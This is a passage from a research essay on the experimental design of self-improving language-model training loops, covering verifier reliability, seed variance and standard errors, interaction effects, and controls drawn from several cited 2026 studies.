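Here μ₀ is the average quality the proposals would settle at without selection, σ₀² is their variance, and β increases as the verifier becomes more reliable. With μ₀ = 0.40, σ₀² = 0.01 and β = 2, quality levels off at 0.42. Doubling either β or σ₀² raises this to 0.44, but doubling both raises it to 0.48, because a good verifier has more to choose from when the proposals vary more. The approximation works only when β·σ₀ is small. β·σ₀ was not small in the paper's experiments with language models, and on one task the formula predicted scores above the maximum.

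Interactions are also harder to measure than the effect of a single part. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) ran one loop with four seeds, training a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what short programs print. After three rounds, the four models answered between 192 and 241 of 889 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If the eight loops varied as much, their comparisons would have these standard errors.

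| Comparison | Runs compared | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One loop against another | 5 and 5 | 1.5 points |
| One part, averaged over the others | 20 and 20 | 0.7 points |
| Interaction of two parts | Four groups of 10 | 1.5 points |
| Interaction of all three | Eight groups of 5 | 2.9 points |

The design could therefore detect a difference of about 1.5 points from a single part, but an interaction of all three would have to be about 6 points to be detected. Self-judged loops may need more seeds. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of a majority-vote loop, which changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Strozzi considered four training runs too few for a reliable estimate and wanted at least five.

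### Experiments that already vary two parts

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* comes closest to varying tasks and checking independently. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to five inhabitants, either mixed together or starting with the easier ones.

| Training | Self-judged | Exact checking |
|---|---|---|
| All puzzles mixed, one round | 41.1% | 48.8% |
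| Easier puzzles first, two rounds | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Exact checking added 7.7 points with mixed puzzles and 8.5 with ordered ones. The 0.8-point difference is well within the noise, so there is no sign that ordering the puzzles changes the effect of exact checking. The ordered version also had an extra round, which could explain some of its advantage. Neither version generated new puzzles as the model improved, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of renewing tasks.

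Qi and colleagues also varied model size and the method of checking together. These are the gains after one round, using the best of four marking thresholds for the self-judged versions.

| Model | Self-judged | Exact checking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.7 points | 15.6 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.6 points | 6.1 points |

Self-judged training achieved about an eighth of the exact checker's gain in the smallest model and about 60% in the two larger ones. This fits the idea that a model must be strong enough before it can teach itself, but a single round can't show which models would keep improving. Self-judged training left the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts largely unchanged, so it seems to have made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

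Self-Guided Self-Play, by Bailey and colleagues, shows a clearer interaction. Newly written theorems raised the estimated ceiling with one training method but hardly at all with another, which made the solver's answers less varied. If all eight loops used the second method, they might stall because of the training method, which the experiment doesn't vary. The researchers should choose a method that keeps the answers varied, and check throughout training that it does.

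Xu and colleagues kept the training problems fixed and changed where the solutions came from. Over three rounds, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests changed by between −1.5 and +3.3 points when it trained on its own solutions selected by majority vote. Selecting them by the true answer gave +1.8 points in a single run. When a much larger model wrote the solutions and they were selected by the same true-answer check, accuracy rose by 13.0 to 15.8 points. Xu and colleagues describe the comparison as changing only the filter, but the larger model also supplied better solutions. The results suggest that better solutions mattered more in this loop than better checking, although they don't show that the model could have found those solutions through a stronger amplification step.

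A comparison can also change more than one factor at once. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports that a closed loop stayed nearly flat, while two loops with an independent verifier reached accuracies 0.45 and 0.46 higher. But the successful loops also searched explicitly for the rule behind the data, so the verifier may account for only part of the gain.

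*Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (Ono Filho, 2026) is the closest match to the eight-loop layout, but it involves no training. A language model wrote programs that construct mathematical objects, and an exact evaluator selected the best. The search could use a notebook of earlier findings, a statement of the main obstacle, and a ban on repeating constructions. Ono Filho ran all eight combinations of these twice on each of nine problems, for 144 runs.

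On average, the search closed 44% of the gap to the best known result with none of these features and 64% with all three. The notebook and the ban showed no interaction (estimate 0.003, interval −0.039 to 0.035). After correction for multiple tests, no single feature had a clear effect either. Nine problems were too few to show which features mattered, even with every combination tested.

### Controls

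The questions in the final test have to be chosen without regard to which ones the base model got wrong. Schröder's original test consisted of questions the base model had failed. The base model got only 12 right when tested, so training could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. The first round appeared to raise accuracy from about 1% to between 10% and 15%, but on a fresh test of 2,340 questions it raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Later rounds raised it to 13.8% and then 16.7%.

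Those later gains may not have depended on repeating the loop. In each round, the current model wrote programs and an interpreter ran them to get their true outputs. A fresh copy of the base model then trained on every program collected so far that a model had mispredicted at least once. Schröder also trained the base model once on the same number of programs, all written by the base model itself, and it reached 14.6%. The loop scored 2.1 points higher, but that difference was inconclusive. The eight-loop experiment needs a similar comparison to separate the benefit of repeated rounds from the benefit of more data.

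The experiment also needs a search-only control, in which the base model gets the same total computation as each loop, including training, and uses all of it to search for proofs. If search alone solves as many theorems, the loop has not extended what the model can do with that much computation, though it may have reduced the computation needed for later answers. Bailey and colleagues ran a version of this control in which the original solver kept sampling proofs, and self-play solved more theorems.

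Confirming that a model almost never solves a problem takes many attempts. If a model fails a problem 128 times in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 2.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight failures. Xu and colleagues gave an untrained model two sets of 128 attempts at each contest problem. In the second set, it solved 7 of the 25 problems that it had never solved in the first. Without this control, someone could have counted those 7 problems (28%) as new abilities.

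A success rate of zero can also result from testing too few problems. In Strozzi's experiment, a model solved none of the three to five examples of some task types, but the same model solved 5% to 38% of tasks of those types in a larger sample.

No stronger model should write solutions, judge proofs or choose tasks in any of the eight loops. A separate run with a stronger model as the teacher would still help test whether the base model can learn harder proofs from good examples. If that run also fails, the problem may be the training method or the test, and the eight stalls would be poor evidence for a deep limit.

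The researchers should count everything else that enters the loop from outside. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, this would include the target theorems, formatting examples, scoring rules, Lean's verdicts, and GPT-5 mini's judgements about which theorems were impossible to prove as written. If only the loops with Lean's checks kept improving, that would be evidence for bootstrapping without a stronger teacher, but not for a closed loop.

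### Why a success and a stall carry different weight

One loop that goes beyond the model's starting reach is enough to refute the claim that every loop must stall within it. Lee and colleagues' addition loop already does this for arithmetic. A critic can still propose a narrower limit, such as one on reasoning without an exact checker. Christiano's scheme is meant for tasks that have no exact checker, so a success in the self-judged loop with new tasks, lemmas and search would be the most informative.

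Stalled loops can't prove a general limit, because some combination of parts is always untried. The cause may be something the researchers didn't think to question. On one of Ono Filho's problems, the search reached a score of 0.3816, below the best known value of 0.4007. Tripling the evaluator's time moved the plateau by only 0.0002. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, reached 0.3872 on the same grid of possible values and 0.3897 on a finer one.

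Ono Filho first suspected that the models lacked the idea behind the best known construction, but a later analysis found that their best answers already had much of its structure. The best known value was a limit that no finite grid could reach, and hand-written constructions of the same kind scored 0.3850 on the original grid and 0.3888 on one 800 times finer. The coarse grid was actually responsible for the plateau, but an earlier test had seemed to rule it out because making the grid four times finer worsened the weaker model's score.

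Under the earlier illustrative numbers, a second strong loop that stalled would still raise the probability of a deep limit from 0.67 to 0.91. This assumes that the two loops would have stalled independently if there were no deep limit. If both used the same flawed training method, the second stall would add almost no evidence.
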